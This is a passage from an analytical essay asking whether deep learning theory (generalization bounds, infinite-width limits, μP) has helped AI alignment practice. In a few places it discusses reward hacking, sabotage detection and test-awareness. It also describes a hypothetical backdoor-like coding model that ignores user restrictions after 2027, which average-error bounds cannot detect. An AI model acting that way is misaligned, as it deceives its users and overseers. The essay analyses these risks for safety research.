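LeCun's examples are also selective. Physicists worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction before they built the first reactor in 1942. Windows on Theory compares alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave the field its theory. Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, before there were products that used it. Cryptography may be the better comparison for alignment. A cipher that has survived every attack so far may still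 be broken by an opponent who searches for a new one, so trial and error gives weak evidence of safety.

Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that competent people have sought a theory of deep learning for decades and would have found it by now if it existed. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, so theorists have only lately had such rich systems to measure. The field has also grown, with newcomers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience, and major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the theory is impossible, but it is less useful to a safety team that has to decide about a release this year and cannot wait decades for a theory.

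### Early theories and old questions

Some theory came early, so lateness cannot explain why practice makes so little use of it. Watanabe's book on singular learning theory appeared in 2009, three years before AlexNet. Hoogland says that the theory had an answer "already two decades ago" to the question of how well a Bayesian learner does on new data from the same source. But alignment researchers began to build tools on it only in the 2020s. Influence functions date from the 1970s, and researchers did not apply them to large language models until 2023. In both cases, the delay came while people found ways to compute the theory's quantities for large networks and reasons to want them.

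Some safety problems have also lasted long enough for slow theoretical work to catch up. Developers have known about adversarial inputs since 2013, and OpenAI was still training its models against them in 2026. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed distribution shift and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Developers still struggle with both. A three-year lag would not make theory too late for a ten-year-old problem. If theory has not changed how safety teams handle these problems, the more likely reasons are that the problems are hard or that too few theorists work on them.

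### Could AI shorten the lag?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, accompany 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Each result took about three hours of computing on average. If proofs in deep learning theory took that little computing, one cause of theory's lag behind practice would nearly disappear.

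So far the results closest to deep learning theory are more modest. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a system of AI agents on nine subproblems drawn from open questions at COLT, the main conference on learning theory. Two runs produced theorems that matched the original question. The other seven gave special cases, results for restricted methods, or theorems that hold only under extra assumptions. AI reviewers within the system checked the proofs, but no proof assistant such as Lean did. The problems covered topics such as privacy and online optimization, and none was about language models.

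Problems in learning theory are awkward for such a system because they often have no fixed statement. A researcher has to choose a model of the data, a training procedure and a measure of success, and a convenient change to any of these can turn the question into an easier one. VALG fixes the statement before it attempts a proof, and if it later has to change the statement, it records the result as a variant. Readers can then see when the question has changed, but not whether the chosen statement has much to do with real networks.

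People still supply most of that judgement. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested general-purpose models on eight research-level proofs and found that statisticians needed to state problems precisely, correct poor strategies and recognize plausible but wrong derivations. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) translated a body of statistical learning theory into Lean, with humans designing the proof strategies and AI agents filling in the steps. The project also exposed unstated assumptions in standard textbooks. METR's November evaluations suggest that this division of work may last for a while. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on work that calls for judgement than on coding, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

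AI also speeds up the practice that theory has to catch up with. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot properly check the estimate. If AI cut a three-year lag to eighteen months and the doubling time from four months to two, the lag would still contain nine doublings. Theory would gain on practice only if AI helped theorists more than engineers, or if the theory concerned something that engineers kept.

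Simon and colleagues consider the more radical possibility that AI will understand itself before people do, which would make human theory pointless. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI. They add that people will need a theory they can read in order to oversee AI, unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. Recent mathematics is not encouraging about readability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes many of the new papers as almost impenetrable to human minds. It also reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a mismatch between OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the Lean version published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. A safety team could rely on a proof it cannot follow if software had verified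 every step, but someone would still have to check that the verified statement is the one the team needs.

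## Did theory fail at its own main question, why networks generalize?

Alignment practice may have taken little from deep learning theory because theorists had little correct theory to offer. Learning theory's central question is why a model that fits its training examples should also do well on new ones. Papers from 2016 and 2019 showed that the usual answer fails for neural networks, and theorists have solved only part of the problem since. This failure probably hurt safety teams less than one might expect, because they have an easier way to get the number that a generalization bound provides.

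### The terms of a bound

For a task with two possible labels, a standard generalization bound looks like this:

test error ≤ training error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Test error here is the error rate over everything the data source could produce, and training error is the error rate on the n training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because any sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The last term, the sampling term, allows for this, like the margin of error in an opinion poll. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is about 0.0055, or half a percentage point.

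The sampling term would be enough if someone had chosen the function before seeing the data. But training chooses it afterwards, and a procedure that can pick from enough functions will find one that fits by coincidence. The complexity term accounts for this. One common version, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the model's class of functions (all those it could represent) can fit random labels, assigned by tossing a coin for each training example. In each round of tosses, the score is the fraction of labels that the best-matching function gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong, and the complexity is the average score over many rounds. A class containing one function has a complexity of 0, because that function matches half the tosses on average, while a class that can match any sequence of tosses has a complexity of 1.

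If a network makes no training errors and its class has complexity 0.02, its test error is at most 0 + 0.02 + 0.0055, or about 2.6%. If the complexity is 1, the bound is 1.0055. No error rate can exceed 1, so theorists call this bound vacuous, meaning true but useless.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks come very close to the useless case. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes with 50,000 for training, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks on it without changing any settings. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, but the networks still fit the random labels, and training took only slightly longer than usual.

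| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random training labels without any tuning for the task.

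For the Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A complexity term that depends only on the class of functions has the same value in both cases. If it is large enough to cover the 90-point gap, it cannot explain why the gap with true labels was only 14 points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that if the class had been simple, training error on random labels would have been high.

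Zhang and colleagues note that the experiment closely resembles the coin-toss definition of complexity. They conclude that the Rademacher complexity of many networks must be close to 1, which makes the two-class bound vacuous even though its sampling term is tiny. They also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than the Inception network's 1.6 million.

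Developers restrain their networks with regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overly complicated fits, but Zhang and colleagues found it neither necessary for good generalization nor sufficient by itself. When they switched off two such techniques, Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Regularization did sometimes prevent memorization, since AlexNet with a penalty on large weights could not fit the random labels.

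### Why a smaller class does not help

Theorists responded with bounds based on the trained network rather than on every network that training could have produced. These bounds used properties such as the size (norm) of the learned weights, their distance from their starting values, and the margin by which the network classified its training examples correctly. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* explains that this was promising because networks trained on true labels tended to have smaller norms and larger margins, so the bounds could distinguish learning from memorizing.

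Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that uniform convergence bounds could get worse as the training data increased. They trained five-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits. With n training examples, test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times the data would reduce test error to 37% of its earlier value and multiply the bounds by at least 4.8. The effect was weaker when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

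They blamed uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all such bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between test error and training error for every function in a class at once. Theorists like it because it covers whichever function training produces. An obvious way to tighten the bound is to leave out of the class any functions that training would never produce.

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case where this cannot work. Each input has a short signal part, which reveals the label, and a long part of random noise. A simple linear classifier takes one step of gradient descent. It learns the signal, but it also stores a trace of the noise in every training example. With their settings, its typical scores are as follows, where a positive score means a correct answer:

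- training example: 4 + 32 = 36
- new example: 4 + about 0 = 4
- training example with its noise reversed: 4 − 32 = −28

The 4 comes from the signal, and the 32 comes from the match between an example's noise and the stored trace of that noise. If the noise has many more dimensions than there are training examples, a new example's noise matches none of the stored traces, so the classifier gets nearly all new examples right. But it gets every training example wrong when the noise in those examples is reversed.

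The noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to turn up as the original, and a uniform convergence bound has to cover it. The classifier gets every example in the reversed dataset wrong, yet its test error is almost 0, so the gap between the two errors is nearly 1. Using a smaller class of functions does not help, because the good classifier itself has this gap. Nagarajan and Kolter kept only classifiers that training produces, all with tiny test errors, and the bound was still almost vacuous.

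A bound may ignore a fraction δ of all datasets, but that isn't enough to exclude the reversed ones. Each original dataset is as likely as its reversal, so removing one member of every pair would mean ignoring half of all datasets. The theorem applies when δ is a quarter or less.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a real network. They trained a wide two-layer network to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, it got all of them wrong. They suggest that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which is why networks generalize, but full of tiny irregularities around the training data, which make the bound useless.

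The word "may" in their title is deliberate. They built their examples to make a point, and their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks with explicit regularization. The classifier also does worse on the special dataset than on new data, which is the opposite of the usual concern. Their argument might therefore not apply to a bound that limits only how much worse a classifier does on new data. According to *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, theorists have since tried to derive such bounds without much practical success.

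Other work suggests the problem affects more than one technique. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in which many complexity measures were negatively correlated with generalization, so they could not rank networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for networks with more parameters than data, no bound based only on the training set and the learned function can be tight in every case. If the training algorithm is accurate on certain data sources, a bound that also takes the algorithm into account cannot be tight in every case either. A bound can still be tight for one network on one task, which is what the most successful reply provides.

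### Bounds that reward short descriptions

The reply uses an older idea. Before seeing the data, a theorist gives each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1, the bound is then

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The class can be any size, because the penalty depends only on the weight assigned to the function that training finds. If the class is finite and all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to the textbook bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. The formula is more useful when simple functions get more weight, for example 2^(−C) for a function that takes C bits to describe. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single function to a distribution over good functions.

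The small Inception network has 1.6 million parameters. Stored at 32 bits each, they give a penalty of about 19, and anything above 1 is useless. To bring the penalty down to 1, the network would have to be simple enough to compress to about 18 kilobytes, less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. At one kilobyte, the penalty would be 0.24.

Random labels can't be compressed, so describing 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all must normally contain at least that much information. Its penalty is about 1.07, and because an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, so the formula can separate the two cases, which the classical bounds could not.

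*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports an earlier result that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would have an error of 90%.

Language models were harder because they are larger and because neighbouring words depend on each other. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, in a form that compresses extremely well. They proved that the model picks the wrong next token (a word or piece of a word) at most 96.41% of the time. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, though it was only slightly better than guessing, which is wrong 99.99% of the time.

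Compression had a price. The team also measured the average surprise per token in bits, where lower is better and guessing gives 15.62.

| Model | Proven limit | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed GPT-2 | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The ordinary model was far better, and its bound was useless. The compressed model had a meaningful bound but often wrote ungrammatical text.

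*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) removed much of the need for compression. It counts tokens as data points instead of documents, using martingales, a mathematical tool for sequences whose later terms depend on earlier ones. A training set has many more tokens than documents, and more data points allow a longer, less compressed description of the model. The paper obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, including the first for models that people use in practice and that write good text.

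*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) then examined why larger models have better generalization bounds when developers increase data and parameters together. The number of parameters per token stays roughly constant, but the larger models' loss varies less from token to token, and storing their weights at lower precision degrades them less.

### Was there ever a mystery?

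Wilson thinks that theorists have had the right tools for decades. He argues that a network's ability to fit random labels is puzzling only to those who measure complexity by the size of the whole class of functions a model can represent. He proposes a "soft inductive bias" instead, which allows every function but prefers simple ones. His example is a very high-degree polynomial with larger penalties on higher powers of x. If the data lie on a line, the model fits a line, even though it is flexible enough to fit pure noise. Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that is not a neural network.

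He gives a similar account of double descent, a pattern he traces back to at least 1989, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Once a model can fit the data perfectly, adding parameters gives it more ways to do so, and a growing share of them are simple. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until they found a network with low training loss. These networks generalized about as well as normally trained ones, which fits the idea in singular learning theory that simpler solutions occupy more volume in parameter space.

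With this argument, theorists no longer have to regard good generalization by a huge network as a contradiction, and they have a formal sense in which such a network can be simple. The argument doesn't explain why training favours compressible networks. Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models seem to be more strongly biased towards simplicity. He also says that neural networks remain distinctive in learning their own representations of data, and that nobody fully understands why they do this so efficiently.

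Nagarajan and Kolter would also object that a good bound on a simplified classifier does not fully explain why the original one works. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a simple classifier with a good bound, but the bound applies to that classifier and not to the original. They suspect that bounds on compressed networks are strong because compression removes the original network's irregularities. This objection is strongest against the bound for the heavily compressed GPT-2 and weaker against the later bounds, which need much milder compression.

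### Hoogland's wider charge

A stronger criticism is that bounds were never a good goal. Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, argues that classical theory gets its assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives wrong. He rejects its starting point of treating learning as a search for the function with the lowest average loss, and he dismisses the theory of the lazy infinite-width limit in one line. He considers the complexity of a whole function class the wrong measure because he thinks the fine structure within the class explains generalization. He writes that bounds mostly serve as "political benchmarks" and that theorists should spend more effort explaining what experimenters observe.

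*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* supports part of the criticism of theory's assumptions and objectives. Classical statistics predicts diminishing returns from more data. If n examples give 90% accuracy, reaching 95% takes roughly another 3n. It also predicts that mixing data from different sources can make learning harder. But large networks often benefit from varied data and sometimes gain new abilities as they grow. The essay compares training them to teaching a student a skill that the student can apply to other problems. A low error rate on one kind of exercise does not measure that broader ability.

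The essay also gives an example of misleading theory. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that general-purpose neural networks were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception, and that designers would have to build in the important features by hand. They based this on the trade-off between models too simple to fit the truth and models so flexible that they fit noise. Their prediction was wrong. Theory of this kind might have done harm if it had guided practice more.

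Hoogland's criticism is partly out of date. He complained in February 2023 that theorists were competing over vacuous bounds with no bearing on systems of interest, but by 2024 there were non-vacuous bounds for a 70-billion-parameter language model. He also called PAC-Bayes and compression methods "oversold", and Wilson disagrees. Wilson thinks a bound explains something if it correctly tracks when networks generalize, while Hoogland wants to know what happens inside the networks.

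One commenter argued that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that Hoogland's preferred replacement, singular learning theory, did this less well than the infinite-width theory he had mocked. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence. He also acknowledged that theorists were doing interesting work outside the classical tradition, so his criticism does not cover the whole field.

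### Would a tight bound have changed a safety decision?

Probably not, because developers can measure a model's error rate on familiar data by testing it on fresh examples. The model is already fixed when the test begins, so the guarantee needs no complexity term. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the sampling term adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error rate. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the best version of Inception got 10.69% of them wrong, so its true error rate is below about 11.9% if the images are fresh. That guarantee is stronger than 16.6% and requires no compression. Researchers have used these images so often that they are no longer entirely fresh, but a developer can usually collect new ones.

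A bound would be more valuable where examples are scarce, since it lets a developer use all of them for training, but it is also weakest there. Suppose a safety team has only 200 recorded cases for building a sabotage detector. If it trains on 100 and tests on the other 100, its margin of error is 12 percentage points. If it trains on all 200 and relies on the bound, the penalty is 43 points even for a detector that takes just 100 bits to describe, about the length of a twelve-letter word.

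Even a perfectly tight bound would leave out what safety teams most need to know. It limits only the average error on new data from the same source as the training data, and an average can hide rare failures. Suppose a coding model trains only on tasks dated before 2027, and two functions fit them perfectly. One always respects the user's restrictions, while the other ignores those restrictions from 2027 onwards. The exception takes only a few extra bits to describe, so the two functions have almost the same bound. Both bounds are correct, because both functions do well on tasks from before 2027, but neither bound helps the team find out which function it has trained.

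Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that bounds may not capture many aspects of language models, such as their biases. They also leave generalization beyond the training distribution to future work. The preference for simplicity that Wilson describes is at least relevant to the coding example, since it slightly favours the function without the exception. To rely on this preference, a safety team would need to know how strong it is in a real training run and what counts as simple for that network. A theory that could answer those questions would help alignment much more than a tighter bound would, but theorists do not yet have one.

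## Are theory's simplified models too far from frontier systems?

Theorists have to analyse training itself to work out how strongly it favours one function over another, and they can do that exactly only for networks much simpler than a frontier model. Safety teams cannot use results that depend on these simplifications. But μP was derived from an extreme simplification and works on large language models, so simplification alone can't explain why theory rarely changes alignment practice. Whether a simplification invalidates a result also depends on the question being studied.

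### What theorists leave out

| Ingredient | Common simplification | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One hidden layer, or several purely linear ones | Dozens of layers or more, with attention |
| Width | Infinitely many neurons | Thousands of neurons per layer |
| Data | Independent random inputs with a simple target | Trillions of tokens of text and code |
| Optimizer | Plain gradient descent with tiny steps | Adam or Muon, with larger and noisier steps |
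| Objective | Squared error on fixed labels | Next-token prediction, then rewards for the model's own output |

Theorists rarely make all five simplifications at once. Simon and colleagues describe two main families of solvable models. Deep linear networks keep several layers but drop every nonlinear step, and they learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Linearized networks keep the nonlinear steps but approximate the output as a linear function of the weights. A few solvable models avoid both shortcuts, but each applies only to a special case, and no general framework covers them.

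The objective matters especially because developers do much of their alignment training with reinforcement learning after pre-training. The dataset in supervised training is fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so its data change along with its weights.

Suppose, for example, that a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its only parameter. Supervised training on the right answer, with the usual loss of −log p, pushes z upwards with strength 1 − p. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer pushes z upwards with an average strength of p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the two strengths are 0.5 and 0.25, but at p = 0.001 they are 0.999 and about 0.001. Reinforcement learning therefore barely changes a model that almost never picks the right answer, even though supervised training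 pushes hardest on such a model.

In reinforcement learning, what a model learns depends on what it happens to try. A model that never tries to cheat on a task, for example, gets no reward for cheating. A theorem that assumes fixed data leaves this out. Simon and colleagues list it as an open question whether anyone can usefully apply solvable models to reinforcement learning.

### One network, two limits

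Width is the simplification that theorists have studied most thoroughly. Take a network with a single input x and N hidden neurons, each with an input weight w and an output weight a:

f(x) = s · (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N) · x

A real network would also pass each w·x through a nonlinear step, but the arithmetic is easier without it. The factor s keeps the output bounded as N grows. Setting s to 1/√N gives the lazy limit, which the neural tangent kernel describes, while 1/N gives the rich limit, also called the mean-field limit.

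Let N be 10,000, and let every weight start at 1 or −1, with a and w agreeing in sign in exactly half of the neurons. For the input 1, the output starts at 0. Suppose the loss falls as the output rises, with a slope of −1. One step of gradient descent then adds η·s·w to each a and η·s·a to each w. With s = 1/√N, a learning rate of 1 changes the output by 2. With s = 1/N, the gradients are a hundred times smaller, and so is the effect of a given weight change on the output. The learning rate therefore has to rise to N to produce the same change.

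| | s = 1/√N (lazy) | s = 1/N (rich) |
|---|---|---|
| Output factor s | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate η | 1 | 10,000 |
| Movement of each weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Neuron that starts at a = 1, w = 1 | 1.01, 1.01 | 2, 2 |
| Neuron that starts at a = 1, w = −1 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0, 0 |
| Rise in the output | 2 | 2 |

Both networks' outputs rise by 2. In the lazy network, each weight moves by only 1%, and the output rises because 10,000 of these small changes all push it the same way. In the rich network, the weights of half the neurons double and those of the other half drop to zero. With a million neurons, the lazy weights would move by only 0.1%, while the rich weights would still move by 100%.

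Each weight in a lazy network moves by about 1/√N and changes the output by about 1/N, so the total change from N weights doesn't depend on N. As N goes to infinity, the hidden values w·x, which are the network's features, stop moving. Training a lazy network therefore amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed random features. In the rich limit, the features move however large N is. Theorists study this limit by following the distribution of weights across neurons instead of tracking each neuron, an approach borrowed from the physics of many interacting particles.

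Finite networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" network with three. When the network's output was multiplied by a small number, the hidden weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a large multiplier, the loss fell but the hidden weights hardly moved.

*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows why a single scale runs from lazy to rich. It starts from a three-layer linear network with nine choices, including the initial size of each layer's weights. Good training imposes six requirements, which fix six of these choices. For example, the output must change at a rate that doesn't depend on width, and no layer can be effectively frozen. Giving the hidden layers a sensible starting size fixes two more, and the remaining choice sets how far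 the features move. In a finite network, behaviour changes smoothly along this scale, and a sharp break appears only at infinite width.

### Why the lazy limit misdescribes real networks

Greg Yang and Edward Hu, who introduced μP in 2021, tested the lazy limit on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Good embeddings solve analogies by arithmetic: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) recounts that the embeddings from the lazy limit were useless for this. Embeddings are hidden representations, which stay at their random starting values in the lazy limit.

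Models with fixed features can also need more data than networks that learn their features. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that feature learning helps when the initial features fit the task badly and training can improve the fit. For example, if the target function is the square of a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, a network that learns its features needs to find 1,000 weights. A method whose fixed features favour no direction must fit a general quadratic function with 500,500 coefficients, so it needs many more examples. Theorists have proved that feature learning has this kind of advantage for several families of target functions, and Simon and colleagues conclude that linearized models often overestimate how much data a network needs.

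Hanin and Nica (2019) noted in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* that wide finite networks trained with large initial learning rates often do better than the infinite-width theory predicts. Their own calculations suggest that networks that are both deep and wide can learn features even in the supposedly lazy regime. The standard lazy limit rules this out because it sends width to infinity while depth stays fixed.

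*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) argues that the usual infinite models do worse because of their optimizer rather than missing features, since an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature the output layer could use. In its account, these models imitate plain gradient descent, while the best finite networks use more sophisticated optimizers such as Adam. The paper constructs an infinite limit for an Adam-like optimizer that still behaves as a kernel, and reports that the performance gap disappears.

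If that result holds widely, the lazy limit could predict accuracy well, but it would still be a poor guide for auditing a model's internals. Auditors look for features that training created, such as a representation of being tested, and training creates no features in the lazy limit.

The lazy limit also describes some stages of training better than others. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Position* that theorems about idealized limits rarely lead to anything an experimenter could observe in a real model, but offers the neural tangent kernel as an exception. If the theory applies, a real network should follow its linearized version early in training and then diverge from it as its features change. Experiments on image classifiers found this pattern.

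Fine-tuning may be another such stage. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the linearized regime during fine-tuning, when developers train an already capable model a little further. Alignment training is largely fine-tuning, so the theory that fails for pre-training may work better where safety teams need it. The theory might explain why He, Xia and Henderson could find data that undo safety training by comparing gradients, since the neural tangent kernel is itself a comparison of gradients. But a long run of reinforcement learning could easily push a model out of this regime, and how far the approximation holds is an empirical question.

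### An idealization that worked

μP comes from the same mathematics of infinite width. The basic idea needs only a sum of random numbers. Add n independent numbers, each with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1, and multiply the total by c. Suppose the aim is a result with a typical size of 2. Because a sum of this kind grows like √n, the best c is 0.2 for n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 10,000. If we write c as α/√n instead, the best α is 2 in both cases, and anyone who finds it with 100 numbers can reuse it with 10,000. μP does the same for the settings of a neural network, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate.

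*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows what goes wrong without it, using a network much like the one above. In the standard setup, the output weights start at about 1/√N and the input weights at about 1, and both layers share a learning rate. The first output doesn't grow with N because the random terms mostly cancel. But one training step adds to each output weight a multiple of the same neuron's input weight. These additions line up with the input weights, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes in proportion to N. A learning rate that changes the output by 1 at width 100 changes it by 100 at width 10,000.

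Dividing the shared learning rate by 100 prevents the explosion, but then the input weights barely learn. In a transformer, the word embeddings have this problem. μP gives each layer its own scaling rule. For plain gradient descent on this network, it starts the output weights at about 1/N, divides their learning rate by N and multiplies the input weights' learning rate by N. Both layers then change the output by an amount that doesn't depend on width. The rules differ for Adam, which already adjusts for the size of the gradients.

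μP also changes attention, the part of a transformer that decides which earlier words to draw on. Attention compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If the lists are unrelated, the total grows like √d, which is why the standard design divides by √d. Training makes the lists related, the total then grows like d, and μP divides by d.

The team tuned small models, copied the settings to large ones and compared the results with conventional tuning.

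| Large model | Small model | Measure | Conventional | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Median BLEU score (higher is better) | 35.00 | 35.33 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Test loss (lower is better) | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.03 | 1.98 |

For the translation model, both methods had the same compute budget for tuning. When the team copied settings from the small translation and BERT models without μP, training of the large models failed. For GPT-3, tuning used 7% as much compute as pre-training, and the finished model performed about as well as a published model twice its size.

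The team disclosed flaws in its GPT-3 comparison. It mistakenly used a different form of attention when it reran the original model, and it trained the μP model at higher numerical precision after lower precision caused repeated failures. The μP model also did worse on one test, a word-prediction task with several worked examples in the prompt. The smaller experiments are cleaner evidence that the method works.

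μP has limits as well. Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, do not transfer, because the right values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best initial weight size transfers across widths but not reliably across depths. The small model cannot be too small, and the team suggests a width of at least about 256.

Nobody fully understands why μP works as well as it does. The theory covers what happens as width goes to infinity, and real models are far from that limit. Yang, Hu and colleagues point out that the small model used for tuning must be wide enough to have nearly the same best learning rate as the large one, but if it were also wide enough to behave like the large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. The best learning rate must therefore converge at a much smaller width than the function the network computes. Simon and colleagues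 cite later work suggesting that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and roughly determine the best settings.

This is a problem for a safety team that wants to transfer findings about behaviour from small models to large ones, as μP does with learning rates. A conclusion about deception in a 40-million-parameter model may not hold for one with hundreds of billions of parameters, because behaviour keeps changing with size.

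### LawrenceC's change of mind

The derivation above needs little more than knowing when random terms cancel, which gives some support to LawrenceC's claim in *Quick Paper Review* that engineers could have found μP without theory. Engineers at OpenAI had also found part of the answer by themselves, using a learning rate ten times lower for the largest GPT-3 model than for the smallest.

An argument that is easy to follow may still have been hard to find. Even with millions of dollars at stake in each large run, engineers kept dividing by √d and sharing one learning rate across layers that needed different ones. OpenAI lowered the shared rate, but that leaves some layers learning too slowly. Yang and Hu learned from the theory that several settings had to change together, which trial and error on one setting at a time would probably have missed.

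A few days later, LawrenceC wrote that the review had perhaps been too harsh. LawrenceC had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then read further. μP builds on work at Google Brain on how signals travel through random networks, and extends the mean-field theory of two-layer networks. LawrenceC now sees a tradition that has made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed, and recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers ahead of singular learning theory.

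The revision is limited, because LawrenceC still thinks that we are far from an established theory of why networks generalize or which features they learn, and that mean-field work does not resolve the puzzles raised by Zhang and by Nagarajan and Kolter. When a reader objected that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, LawrenceC agreed that it has little bearing on safety by itself. LawrenceC saw one indirect benefit, which is that μP would discourage people from using the lazy limit as their model of a network, but doubted that many safety researchers were doing so.

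μP is arguably strong evidence that idealized theory can change engineering, but almost no evidence that such theory has changed alignment practice. Reducing the compute needed for hyperparameter tuning helps a company train any large model, whether or not the model behaves as intended.

### Double descent, grokking and lottery tickets

Theorists also simplify by choosing small, strange phenomena that are easy to reproduce. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) examines three of the most popular and finds that none matters much in practice to people training large models.

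The temporary rise in test error in double descent depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, and it should disappear with suitable regularization, which developers normally use. That may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find this rise.

In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples but fails on new ones until, much later, it suddenly succeeds on those too. The typical case is a small network learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a twelve-hour clock, so 10 + 5 = 3. The delay between memorizing and generalizing shrinks as the dataset grows, and attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Researchers can produce it with other kinds of data, but only by making the initial weights far too large.

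The lottery ticket hypothesis states that a large random network contains a much smaller one that would do equally well if trained alone. Experiments support it, but the known way to find the small network starts by training the large one, so it doesn't avoid the training it was meant to replace. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis with Michael Carbin, said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research it.

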